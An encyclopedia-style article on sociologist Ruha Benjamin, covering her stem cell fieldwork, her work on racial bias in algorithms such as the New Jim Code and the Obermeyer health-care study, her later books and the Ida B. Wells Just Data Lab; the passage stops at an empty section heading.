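# Ruha Benjamin: career, books and public role of a sociologist of race, science and technology

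## Education, early academic posts and the stem cell study

Ruha Benjamin is a sociologist at Princeton University who studies how science, medicine and technology reproduce social inequality. Her best-known idea is the "New Jim Code", a name for new technologies that repeat older racial discrimination while seeming more objective. She also founded the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab, a research group at Princeton. Before developing the idea or founding the lab, she spent about a decade working on genetics and stem cells.

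Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social interests and values shape science and technology, and how science and technology shape society in return. Scholars call this two-way process "co-production", and *Race for Cures* (Benjamin, 2014) describes the idea as central to STS. For example, laboratories made many embryonic stem cell lines with eggs from fertility clinics, where most donors were white, so a social pattern shaped a technical product. Some researchers worried that later treatments would suit white patients best, so they looked for "diverse" donors and sorted people by race to find them. In Benjamin's view, that search strengthened the belief that racial groups differ by nature, so the science also shaped society.

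### Degrees and appointments

Benjamin earned a BA in sociology and anthropology from Spelman College in 2001, then an MA (2004) and a PhD (2008) in sociology from the University of California, Berkeley. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ruha Benjamin* (2024), she was a postdoctoral fellow at UCLA from 2008 to 2010 and an assistant professor at Boston University from 2010 to 2014. At UCLA's Institute for Society and Genetics, she studied "genomic sovereignty", policies by which governments claim control over the genetic samples and data of their own populations. She published an article on it, "A Lab of Their Own", in 2009.

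She also held a visiting fellowship in Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society in 2012–2013, during which she finished her first book. A biography in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Talking Biopolitics with Ruha Benjamin Interviewed by Marcy Darnovsky* (2013) shows that the fellowship overlapped with her Boston post. Some profiles, including Princeton University's *Princeton Professor Ruha Benjamin awarded MacArthur 'genius' grant* (2024), place the fellowship before Boston.

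Benjamin joined Princeton in 2014 as an assistant professor of African American studies. *Ruha Benjamin*, a profile from those years by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, lists two projects that followed her first book. One compared the uses of genomics in South Africa, India and the United States, and the other experimented with science fiction as a research method. She was a member of the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research center in the same town, in 2016–2017. Princeton University's *Trustees approve three faculty promotions* (2017) records her promotion to associate professor from 1 July 2017, and its *Board approves faculty promotions* (2020) records her promotion to full professor from 16 January 2021. By October 2024 she held a named chair, the Alexander Stewart 1886 Professorship. She probably received it after the 2021 promotion, because the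 notice of that promotion lists her only as professor.

### A social scientist among the bioengineers

Benjamin's first book grew out of her doctoral research, which began with an unusual placement. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. California voters responded in November 2004 by passing Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to spend it.

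CIRM (2006) announced its first grants, $12.1 million for training programs at 16 institutions. This was enough for 169 trainees in the first year, 12 of them at Berkeley. Every program had to offer a course on the social, legal and ethical implications of the research. Benjamin joined the first cohort as a doctoral student. She recalled in BU Today's *CAS Prof's Book Explores Social Impact of Stem Cell Research* that the organizers wanted one law student and one social scientist in a group otherwise made up of bioengineers, and that she was the social scientist.

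Benjamin said scientists at CIRM kept asking her "why these communities don't trust us" and why people would not sign up for clinical trials. Nobody asked her to explain why so many others were excited about treatments that did not yet exist. She decided to study both groups, so her research covered the scientists and officials as well as the people they hoped to recruit. CIRM helped fund this critical study of itself, along with the National Science Foundation and the UCLA institute.

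Her main fieldwork ran from August 2005 to August 2007. She sat in on CIRM board meetings, scientific retreats, legislative hearings and industry conferences, and interviewed 63 people who were promoting, carrying out or criticizing the initiative. She also spent time at an urban teaching hospital that had a sickle cell clinic and a program for storing and transplanting umbilical cord blood. She calls the hospital "Garvey" to protect the people in it. Her dissertation, "Culturing Consent: Science and Democracy in the Stem Cell State", followed in 2008. Stanford University Press published the book, *People's Science: Bodies and Rights on the Stem Cell Frontier*, in 2013.

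### The vote and the board

*People's Science* begins with the election. On the same ballot as the stem cell measure, Californians rejected Proposition 72, which would have required sizable companies to provide health insurance for their employees. Voters had funded the search for possible future cures but turned down wider access to existing care. In *Stem Cell Initiatives as a New Window into Health Disparities*, the sociologist Jill Fisher (2016) uses Benjamin's figures to compare California's nearly $300 million a year with the less than $25 million that the National Institutes of Health had awarded to stem cell researchers in 2003. The two election results are weak evidence of what voters thought, because one measure borrowed money while the other put a cost on employers, and the health measure lost only narrowly.

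Proposition 71 also wrote a "right to research" for scientists into the state constitution. Benjamin interprets this using "bioconstitutionalism", the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for moments when advances in biology lead people to renegotiate what the state owes its citizens. Patients gained no matching right to steer the research or use its results.

That left the governing board as the main place where the public might have a say. Accounts of its make-up differ. Fisher writes that 29 other diseases had representatives on it, but 29 was the size of the whole board. The law, as reproduced in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), distributes the seats as follows:

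| Seats | Who fills them | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Executives of five University of California campuses | The campus chancellors |
| 12 | Executives of other universities, nonprofit research institutions and life science companies | Governor, lieutenant governor, treasurer and controller |
| 10 | Disease advocates | The same four officials (8) and the leaders of the two legislative houses (2) |
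| 2 | Chair and vice chair | The board, from the four officials' nominees |

The ten advocates' seats cover spinal cord injury, Alzheimer's disease, both types of diabetes, multiple sclerosis or ALS, heart disease, cancer, Parkinson's disease, mental health and HIV/AIDS. None covers sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that in the United States mainly affects African Americans, although both campaigns had used it to win votes. Opponents said the measure would neglect cord blood treatment for sickle cell, and supporters answered that it would fund the treatment. The Sickle Cell Disease Foundation endorsed the "yes" side. In *Organized ambivalence*, Benjamin (2011) counts it as one of only two patient groups that did so but did not later gain representation among the advocates' seats.

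Benjamin told BU Today that candidates for the board also went through a "litmus test" to see whether they were true believers. She gave no example. The law sets no such test for most seats, but it comes close for the two most powerful, requiring the chair and vice chair each to have a documented history of successful stem cell advocacy. The first chair, Robert Klein, had led the "yes" campaign and given it more than $3 million, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *ICOC Members*.

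An outside review supports part of her criticism. The Institute of Medicine's *CIRM's Governance Structure* (2013) found that the rules for filling the board created conflicts of interest for most of its members. In August 2012, 14 of the 28 members came from institutions that received CIRM money. The reviewers did not look for misconduct and found none, and they thought the arrangement had served the agency well in its early years. They focused on independent oversight, and their review offers little evidence for or against Benjamin's criticism of who got to set priorities.

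### Disability and egg donation

Patients disagreed about what they wanted from the research, which Benjamin illustrates with two advocates. One, a father whose adult son had a spinal cord injury, backed the initiative because he hoped that science would return people like his son to normal life. The other, a disability rights and racial justice activist with muscular dystrophy, thought the campaign devalued disabled people and remarked that many others "make money off of disability". The father saw disability as a medical problem, a view that fitted into a campaign for cures more easily than the activist's. The activist saw it largely as a matter of civil rights, which a cure decades away did nothing to address.

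The chapter on egg donation describes a similar disagreement inside CIRM's ethical standards committee. Some stem cell methods need human eggs, and committee members discussed donation as a right that women of all backgrounds should have. Maranto (2013) recounts in *Inside the Stem Cell Shell Game* that the women's health advocate Susan Fogel objected that nobody could give informed consent while researchers did not know all the effects of egg extraction. When BU Today asked Benjamin about paying donors, she opposed payment until someone had tracked the long-term health effects.

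### The sickle cell grant

In the 2011 article, Benjamin writes that CIRM awarded over $50 million in its first round of grants and turned down the only applicant that mainly served sickle cell patients. Fisher repeats that the first grant cycle excluded the disease. Other records suggest that the rejection came in a later round. The first grants were training awards totaling $38.9 million over three years, which the board approved in September 2005, according to California Healthline's *Stem Cell Oversight Committee Awards First Research Grants*. UCSF (2005) listed the Children's Hospital of Oakland Research Institute, which treated and studied sickle cell disease, among the institutions cooperating in one of the funded programs, the Gladstone Institutes' training program.

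The dispute that Benjamin describes matches one from January 2008 over money for new laboratory buildings. CIRM's scientific reviewers had recommended rejecting the Oakland institute's bid for a sickle cell facility. Its president, Bertram Lubin, appealed to the board in a letter, which the blog California Stem Cell Report covered in *Rejected CIRM Grant Applicant Seeks Reversal of Action* (2008). Lubin argued that the institute's work with cord blood could cure patients soon, while some approved projects had only "distant and uncertain prospects". He also cited Proposition 71's wording on the medical needs of California's diverse population. The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns on minority health, wrote in support.

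The board refused by 10 votes to 5, according to California Stem Cell Report's *'California Has Changed Everything'* (2008). Some members who voted no argued that the appeal broke the agency's procedures and was unfair to the other rejected applicants. Gerald Levey, dean of UCLA's medical school, predicted "chaos" if the board gave Lubin extra time to present the case, because dozens of others would want the same. Jeff Sheehy, who held the HIV/AIDS seat, called funding the laboratory "a no-brainer". By Benjamin's account, he also warned that CIRM would need these same communities for clinical trials and would struggle to recruit people it had given no reason to trust it. In May 2008 the agency awarded $271 million to 12 other institutions, according to California Healthline's *California Stem Cell Agency Awards $271M For 12 New Facilities*.

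Benjamin's claim about the first grants does not hold up, but the rest of her account of the vote does. Nothing in the record suggests that board members voted no because of the disease or the patients, but her argument does not depend on that. It depends only on the fact that a board with no sickle cell seat decided on procedural grounds whether to make an exception for sickle cell.

### Six percent

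The most original part of the book concerns families who already had access to a stem cell treatment. Doctors at Garvey could treat a child with sickle cell disease by transplanting cord blood from a healthy newborn sibling whose tissue matched. The program had stored about 2,000 units of cord blood, 500 of them from sickle cell families. Only 6 percent of sickle cell families with a good match went ahead, compared with 60 percent of eligible families of children with beta thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder.

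The program's lead caseworker attributed the gap to culture. She called sickle cell patients "fatalistic" and thought that they might not trust medicine but that thalassaemia patients trusted it absolutely. Benjamin heard in this the stereotypes that African Americans fear science and Asian Americans love it.

Part of the gap has a medical explanation, which she accepts. About 85 percent of transplant patients survived without major complications, but 5 percent died. Without a transplant, a child with thalassaemia faces monthly blood transfusions for life, so the risk may look worth taking. Sickle cell disease varies much more. Some patients have strokes at five, while others have occasional pain that their families learn to manage, and doctors cannot tell parents which course to expect. Declining the transplant can therefore be reasonable.

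Benjamin thinks this is still too narrow, because it treats each family as weighing the odds in isolation, when the families already knew the hospital from ordinary visits. One patient told her of waiting eight hours in an emergency room while people with scraped knees were seen first. At another hospital, staff had written a "behavior contract" threatening disruptive patients with discharge or the police, and a nurse there believed that her colleagues applied it selectively to sickle cell patients. Researchers also sought the same families' participation. The transplant was a clinical trial, and Garvey, which stored cord blood free of charge, asked families on its consent form whether researchers could use the blood once the family no longer needed it. Most did not object.

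Her fullest portrait is of Sethe Hart, a grandmother raising a 15-year-old with the disease. When a lung specialist prescribed the girl an inhaler for a month, Hart planned to take her on daily walks instead, and expected the clinic to credit the inhaler when her breathing improved. Hart had refused every study anyone offered her, but she did not object to taxpayers funding stem cell research. Benjamin argues that Hart, whom a survey might classify as distrustful, trusted other things, mainly exercise, her church and what she had seen happen to other children.

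Benjamin uses the term "ambivalence-in-action" to describe how the families, both hopeful and wary, acted on both feelings by building routines of care they could control. She calls the ambivalence "organized" because hospitals and agencies kept producing it by offering uncertain treatments, blurring care with research, and using sickle cell patients as political symbols but then leaving them off the board.

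The argument is persuasive as a correction to the caseworker's theory, but less so as an explanation of the 6 percent. Benjamin doesn't say how many families are behind either percentage, and both come from a single program. Hart's story is about an inhaler and applies to transplants only by analogy. Benjamin writes that she did not offer the stories as proof of any hypothesis about why families decline. The stories show that refusal can be well reasoned, but her method could not settle how much of the gap comes from medical risk and how much from bad experience in hospitals.

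Benjamin's other question was about people who trusted the research. In *Race for Cures* she describes a white doctor in the Garvey clinic who disliked experimental procedures and avoided sending patients to specialists who favored them, yet nobody called him distrustful. She compares him with Richard Gaskin, an African American rapper with a spinal cord injury who campaigned enthusiastically for stem cell research. The two cases contradict the assumption that white people trust medicine and Black people do not. Benjamin criticizes Gaskin's sponsors more than the doctor, because she thinks researchers can use such a spokesman to make a field look welcome in communities whose concerns they have not addressed. Survey evidence complicates her case without overturning it. In a study of 717 people that she cites, Black respondents were more likely to expect doctors to experiment on them without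 consent. In another, Black and white respondents differed little in their trust of the individual researchers and clinicians they dealt with, but differed more in their trust of research in general. The second result fits her view that the problem lies with institutions.

### Reviews, and sickle cell treatment since

Fisher admired Benjamin's decision to follow a ballot measure when many STS scholars would have gone to a laboratory to study stem cells. Fisher thought the chapters on disability and race were the strongest, but found the political story "at times somewhat cursory" and noted that the book is not an in-depth ethnography. That limitation matters in the sickle cell chapters, where much of the argument rests on a few families. Maranto was a friendly reader, since she was writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, whose staff Benjamin had interviewed. She called the book "nuanced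 and incisive" but wished that the last chapter, on how to run science more democratically, had contained more of Benjamin's own thinking and less of other people's.

The sharpest objection to *People's Science* (2013) came from the trade magazine Publishers Weekly. Its reviewer pointed out that after the 2008 rejection, CIRM had granted $9.2 million for sickle cell research and added a sickle cell expert to its board, and that Benjamin mentions neither. This is a real omission because the book puts so much emphasis on the rejection. The expert must have filled an existing seat, though, since the law still reserved none for the disease in 2010.

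CIRM has kept funding sickle cell research since then, including through a later award described in Technology Networks' *Stem Cell Agency Board Funds Cancer, Sickle Cell Disease and Vision Loss*. Its board can now have up to 35 members, including nurses, according to CIRM's *Our Governing Board*, and the board list from CIRM (2024) includes an Accessibility and Affordability Working Group. In December 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, Casgevy and Lyfgenia, which use a patient's own blood stem cells and so don't require a matching sibling. Their makers set list prices of $2.2 million and $3.1 million per patient, so access depends heavily on what public and private insurers agree to cover.

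## The books on technology, race and imagination

Benjamin published two books on technology in 2019, six years after *People's Science*. The better known is *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*, in which she develops the idea of the New Jim Code. She traces the book partly to her childhood. *The Ghost in the Machine*, a review in The Nation, recounts her memory of police helicopters flying so low over her grandmother's house in Los Angeles that the roof shook.

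### The New Jim Code

Benjamin begins the book's introduction, "The New Jim Code," by discussing names. She cites a hiring study in which applicants with White-sounding first names received 50 percent more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-sounding names. Using software to screen applications may not remove this bias. Computer scientists at Princeton found that an algorithm trained on online writing had picked up the bias of the people who wrote it, linking White-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones.

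Benjamin defines the New Jim Code as the use of new technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people promote and perceive as more objective or progressive than earlier discriminatory systems. This reputation for fairness makes people less likely to challenge the technologies' results.

The name "New Jim Code" adapts the title of *The New Jim Crow*, by the legal scholar Michelle Alexander. Jim Crow, a character in an 1832 minstrel show that mocked Black people, later became the common name for legal segregation in the American South. Alexander argued that mass imprisonment had created a new racial caste system without mentioning race. The authorities label a disproportionate number of Black people as criminals, and the law then permits discrimination against criminals. Benjamin extends this argument to automated decisions about jobs, schooling, health care and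 housing. Alexander emphasizes policies that claim to ignore race, but Benjamin thinks the New Jim Code can also work through systems that openly register racial difference, sometimes as a celebration of diversity.

One of her examples is California's gang database. An audit found that 87 percent of the people listed were Black or Latino and that some were babies under one year old, including a few recorded as "self-described gang members". Federal rules required records to be removed after five years, but some were not due for removal for more than a century. Benjamin uses the case to show how hard it is to get rid of a label once an official system has recorded it.

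### Four forms of discriminatory design

Benjamin uses the term "discriminatory design" for design choices that build in unequal treatment, whether or not anyone intends it. She divides it into four forms and gives each a chapter.

Engineered inequity covers designs that explicitly amplify social hierarchies. In *Engineered Inequity*, Benjamin (2019) illustrates it with Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies. The developers had trained the software on labeled photographs, and it scored contestants on wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin color and other features. All but six of the 44 winners were White, and the organizers admitted that "the robots did not like people with dark skin". Benjamin does not give the entrants' racial make-up, so readers can't tell from her figures how much of the imbalance came from the software.

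Default discrimination occurs when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. The main example in Benjamin's *Default Discrimination* (2019) is a score that predicted whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would offend again. Journalists at ProPublica found that the score was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabeled white defendants as low risk. The questionnaire had no question about race, but it covered work, money and neighborhood, all of which discrimination had already affected. Benjamin also rejects the usual practice of checking such predictions against the recorded crime rate, because police partly produce that rate by choosing where to patrol.

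In *Coded Exposure*, Benjamin (2019) discusses technologies that fail to register Black people or that expose them to surveillance, and she finds both in photography. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak supplied photo laboratories with "Shirley cards", reference pictures of a White woman that technicians used to standardize skin tones. Darker faces came out underexposed. Black parents complained about their children's school photographs, but the industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that pictures of their goods lacked detail. In apartheid South Africa, by contrast, officials used Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which had a button to boost the flash, to photograph Black citizens clearly for the passbooks that restricted their movements. Black employees of Polaroid in the United States led a protest campaign, and after seven years of pressure the company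 left South Africa.

Technological benevolence refers to products that are meant to reduce bias or hardship but do the opposite. The Nation describes one of Benjamin's examples, virtual reality courses that train prisoners for jobs. The courses do nothing about employers' background checks, which may rule out the same people after release. Full Stop's review highlights her discussion of electronic monitoring, which supporters present as an alternative to prison. Benjamin sees it as a way of extending imprisonment into people's homes and neighborhoods.

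The categories overlap. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, Benjamin (2019) places them on a spectrum from the most obvious to the most oblivious, and attributes the differences partly to how companies present themselves. *Race After Technology*, a review from the African American Intellectual History Society (AAIHS), describes an automated passport system that rejected a Black woman's photograph because it read her afro as a dark background, and calls this "a perfect example" of engineered inequity. But the reviewer also says the system was supposed to help everyone, so default discrimination or coded exposure would fit at least as well. The four categories are more useful for noticing problems than for classifying them.

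### Discrimination without intent

Benjamin's most contested claim is that a technology can be racist even if nobody meant it to be. She argues against the linguist John McWhorter, who wrote in *Time* that machines cannot be racists because "they have neither brains nor intention". He was discussing Google's photo software, which had labeled two Black friends as gorillas in 2015, and he pointed out that nobody at Google "giggled" while programming it to do so.

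Benjamin agrees that robots have no minds, but replies that courtrooms, banks and emergency rooms have none either, yet legal codes, financial practices and medical care often produce racist outcomes. She imagines an insurance adjuster who enters credit scores into a formula and means no one any harm. Because past government policy deliberately concentrated wealth among White people, the adjuster's routine calculation continues the effects of that policy. A Black programmer could also write biased software, because she works under the same commercial pressures as her colleagues and may lack the power to resist them.

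Benjamin holds people responsible once the harm is known. She writes that if those who could design a product differently "choose business as usual", they are perpetuating a racist system, whatever their personal beliefs. The reviewer Hannah Robbins Hopkins quotes her statement that lack of intention "is not a viable alibi".

Benjamin's simplest case is the automatic soap dispenser. Its infrared sensor detects light reflected from a hand, and darker skin absorbs more of that light, so the dispenser may not respond. Benjamin accepts this explanation but finds it incomplete because it leaves out why the manufacturer chose that sensor and why nobody noticed the fault in testing.

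The dispute is partly about the word "racist". McWhorter uses it for a state of mind, while Benjamin follows a tradition in which it also describes institutions and their results, which Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton called "institutional racism" when they introduced the term in 1967. Her usage suits the soap dispenser, where motives explain very little. But critics who don't use intent as the test need another way to distinguish discrimination from other differences between groups, and Benjamin uses different measures in different examples. She counts winners for the beauty contest and cites false alarm rates for Broward County.

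### The health care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, measured a similar problem much more precisely. It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely see how these products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records. The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

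The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but no information on race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The scores predicted cost fairly for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent.

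Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| Method | Black share of patients above the 97th percentile |
|---|---|
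| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Simulated replacement of healthier White patients | 46.5% |
| New algorithm predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| New algorithm predicting chronic illness | 26.7% |

The study's best-known figure, the rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from the simulation. Changing the target from cost to illness raised the share less, but still nearly doubled it. These are all shares of the patients who would have been selected, not of those who received more help. Doctors' judgment made little difference. Black patients were 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

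The study also shows a problem with Benjamin's argument about crime predictions, in which she seems to favor comparing a group's share of the people flagged with its share of the population. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the hospital sample and a larger share of the patients the original algorithm flagged, so by that standard it already favored them. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

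In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary that *Science* published with the study, Benjamin welcomed the study as a rare look inside a working system. She explained its importance through Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951 and died of it. Benjamin imagined the hospital using a modern risk tool based on cost. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the tool would have underestimated how much care Lacks needed, and staff would have sent her home. Lacks was in fact admitted to a segregated ward under openly discriminatory rules, but in Benjamin's version staff could discriminate without such rules because the spending data already reflected segregation.

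She also criticized the researchers' suggestion that "something about the interactions of Black patients with the health care system" led to lower use of care. She thought this wording hid who was responsible. Black patients do not cost less, she wrote, so much as "they are valued less", and the problem is a lack of trustworthiness in medicine rather than a lack of trust among patients. Here she applied the argument of *People's Science* to an algorithm. She wanted researchers to move from tools that assess individual risk to tools that assess how institutions produce risk, so the public could hold those institutions accountable.

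Her explanation goes further than the data. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible causes of the spending gap, including discrimination by doctors but also transport, work schedules and child care, and do not separate their effects. They do cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black, which supports the view that the medical encounter matters. But their results are in some tension with Benjamin's warnings about technical fixes, because choosing a better target for the prediction would have helped Black patients even if hospitals had changed nothing else.

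The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a prediction that combined cost with health, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under the Affordable Care Act that prohibits federally funded health providers from discriminating through tools that support care decisions. The rule also gave providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The 2019 algorithm did not use race as an input, so the general prohibition would cover it more clearly than the duty to identify such tools.

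Benjamin has not rejected such tools altogether. Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias if we use them wisely* (2023) quotes her as saying that technology "can play a role" if people take "the social infrastructure" seriously. In *Race After Technology*, she answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether every form of automated prediction has racist effects.

### How reviewers judged the book

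The Nation's reviewer admired *Race After Technology* but wrote that its many secondary sources can make it "feel more like a literature review than a focused thesis". The description is fair, since other researchers carried out the hiring study, the analysis of the Florida scores and the history of the Shirley cards. Benjamin did two years of fieldwork for her earlier book, *People's Science*. The newer book contributes by connecting cases that specialists had studied separately, and the reviewer thought it worked best when she did this.

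With this method, she depends on the quality of other people's reporting. In the chapter on engineered inequity, she uses news reports to describe a Chinese system that would rate citizens' behavior and require them to enroll from 2020. China has built many blacklists and local rating schemes, but it did not introduce a single compulsory score for every citizen in 2020.

It is also unclear how much a collection of failures can prove. In *Science & Technology Studies*, the reviewer Jackson Longworth agrees with Benjamin that people wrongly treat such incidents as "one-offs" when they are symptoms of something deeper. Benjamin describes how Google Maps read Malcolm X Boulevard in Brooklyn aloud as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". Teaching a computer to read Roman numerals had been difficult, and she takes the mistake as a sign of whose needs programmers had in mind. That is plausible, but one mispronounced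 street name can't show how often such errors affect Black people rather than others. The health care study is stronger evidence because the researchers examined all the eligible patients, including those for whom the algorithm worked well.

In *Discriminatory data* (2020), a largely favorable review in *Radical Philosophy*, Edna Bonhomme raises a more specific doubt, writing that it is "not always clear how far technology can or does codify beauty". This bears on Beauty AI, because a contest that ranks selfies may reflect existing standards of beauty without strengthening them much. Benjamin's definition requires only that a technology reproduce an inequality. Her larger claim, that technology often deepens inequality, requires a comparison with what people would have decided without it, and most of her examples do not include one.

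### Captivating Technology, Viral Justice and Imagination

Benjamin's other 2019 book, *Captivating Technology*, is an edited collection on policing and prisons. It follows tools such as ankle monitors and predictive policing software as they spread into hospitals, schools, banks and shopping malls. According to the publisher's page, its evidence includes historical, biographical and speculative work. Benjamin also uses research by two of the contributors in *Race After Technology*, Lorna Roth's on color film and Tamara Nopper's on online lenders' judgments of character. The collection draws on more specialist research than the monograph, but its separate studies do not form a single argument as the monograph does.

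Benjamin wrote *Viral Justice* (2022), which is part memoir, after the Covid-19 pandemic and protests against police violence had led her to think more about small, everyday actions. The title refers to her hope that such actions can spread like a virus. She connects her father's early death with the chronic stress of racism, and describes her brother's experience of the criminal justice system and her own difficulties with health care as a young mother. She also describes people who are already trying to change things, including birth doulas, who support women through pregnancy and labor, and tenants who organize against their landlords. Family history can show how several kinds of inequality affect one person, but it can't establish how much each contributed to a death or an arrest. It is also unclear how far the local efforts she describes would spread.

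In her short book *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024), Benjamin argues that a few powerful people impose what they imagine on everyone else. In her account, people imagined racial hierarchy and then built it into laws and institutions, so others can imagine and build alternatives. She uses examples from education, art and activism to argue for what is possible, but does not set out to test which alternatives work.

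*Viral Justice* and *Imagination* differ from *People's Science* and *Race After Technology* in purpose as well as evidence. The earlier books mainly explain how institutions and products create unequal results, and only their closing chapters concentrate on alternatives. The later books give alternatives much more room and address general readers who might act on them. *Imagination* was still Benjamin's latest book in December 2024, when she discussed it with Hendrix (2024) in *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin*.

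## The Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab

Benjamin tried out alternatives before she wrote whole books about them. In December 2018, the year before *Race After Technology* came out, she started the group that became the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. Princeton undergraduates in the lab work with community organizations to interpret data on inequality and publish guides, maps and reports that anyone can use.

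### Founding and name

The lab began as a workshop that Benjamin held while she was a faculty fellow at Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, which was running a year of talks and classes on how data shapes research and daily life. The workshop took place the day after the keynote lecture by Safiya Noble, whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* argues that search engines reinforce racism. The Center's *Year of Data*, an announcement from the time, dates the lecture to 6 December 2018. A later Center page, *JUST Data Lab*, places the program in 2017–2018, but the earlier announcement settles the date.

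The Center's announcement, *Introducing the JUST DATA lab* (2018), describes an invitation-only event with sessions on housing and economic justice, policing and abolition, and public health and environmental justice. In each session, presenters would introduce data and the existing research on it, then propose a hands-on activity. Respondents would discuss how to use the material in classrooms and communities, including in a new Princeton course. Benjamin planned to put the results online for free. The "lab" in 2018 was therefore a meeting for writing teaching materials and had no research staff.

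Sources disagree about when the lab was founded. Princeton dates it to 2018, while the MacArthur Foundation lists Benjamin as its founding director since 2020. The foundation does not explain its date, but either of two changes that year could account for it. In the summer, Benjamin recruited dozens of students for the lab's first large research project. The lab's name also changed, from the Just Data Lab to the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. The Center's *Inside the JUST DATA Lab with Trina Swanson ’20* (2020) still used the short name in July, but *2020 Rapid Response Grant* (Garaffa, 2020) used the full one by 21 October.

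The lab's name puns on "just data", a phrase people use to mean that something contains no opinion. In Princeton University's *Not JUST Data*, Cierra Robson, a former student of Benjamin's who became the lab's associate director, says that no data are objective and that people have to make data just, "as in justice". More modestly, Benjamin wants researchers to be "as rigorous about the stories as they are the statistics".

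Ida B. Wells (1862–1931) was a Black journalist who investigated lynchings, the killings white mobs used to terrorize Black Americans after slavery. In *Ida B. Wells*, Bethune (2026) recounts how Wells traveled with a pistol to the sites of mob attacks and interviewed Black residents. After she published an editorial against lynching, death threats drove her out of Memphis. She also printed data tables beside her articles, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) credits these with making her a hero to data journalists today.

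Wells's fullest count of lynchings is *The Red Record* (1895), which Robson calls the tradition "from which we come". Wells took her figures from lists in the *Chicago Tribune*, a white-owned newspaper, so that defenders of lynching could not easily dismiss them. She sorted the deaths by the offense the mob alleged. Defenders claimed that mobs were punishing rape, but her tables showed that most victims had not even been accused of it. Wells needed readers to accept her count so that they would give up the defenders' story. Her book is therefore a better model for Benjamin's rule about stories and statistics than for Robson's claim that no data are objective.

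### How the lab works

The lab belongs to Princeton's Department of African American Studies and pays its undergraduate research associates. According to the lab, they work with community partners on projects such as mapping the companies that help the government monitor immigrants and making tools for small business owners who have been in prison. According to its *Get Involved* page, the lab can hire only Princeton undergraduates and does not accept volunteers. Artists, writers and outside fellows have also joined for limited periods.

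The past sponsors the lab lists are all parts of the university, including the Center for Digital Humanities, the information technology office, the Lewis Center for the Arts, and more than a dozen departments and programs. The list does not include amounts. In 2020 the Center for Digital Humanities sponsored one student, and a grant from Princeton's Humanities Council supported two more.

The Pandemic Portal is the lab's largest documented project. About 40 undergraduates worked on it in the summer of 2020, in teams covering ten subjects: health care, mental health, Covid-19 testing and treatment, housing, work, education, policing, prisons, mutual aid and the arts. The name comes from an essay by the novelist Arundhati Roy, who described the pandemic as "a portal, a gateway between one world and the next".

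The project grew out of Benjamin's fear that early Covid-19 statistics would lead the public to blame the people who were suffering most. The figures showed that the disease was hospitalizing and killing people of color at disproportionate rates. At a press conference that April, a government official urged people of color to "step up" and avoid tobacco, alcohol and drugs. The Portal's teams set out to publish the same kind of data alongside information about housing, jobs and medical care.

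Trina Swanson, a recent graduate on the four-person testing team, told the Center for Digital Humanities partway through the summer that her team followed pandemic news and data, met regularly with the other teams, and interviewed activists and organizers about their work. The team planned to choose a partner organization next and decide with it what to make, possibly a toolkit or an opinion article. By October the team had produced a guide to Covid-19 testing for Black people, which also covered how to protect their personal health information.

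Among the other teams, the health care team wrote a guidebook on Black mothers' mental health and care for postpartum depression, and the prisons team published a data report on pandemics and prisons. The education team worked with the South End Technology Center in Boston to interview high school students over Zoom. Garaffa reports that the students generally said their motivation, mental health and ability to learn had fallen sharply after schools moved online. Some had to look after siblings or had nowhere to study. Garaffa does not say how many students the team interviewed, and those who agreed to take part may not have been typical. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing what made remote learning hard than for measuring how many students struggled.

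### Two projects: policing and housing

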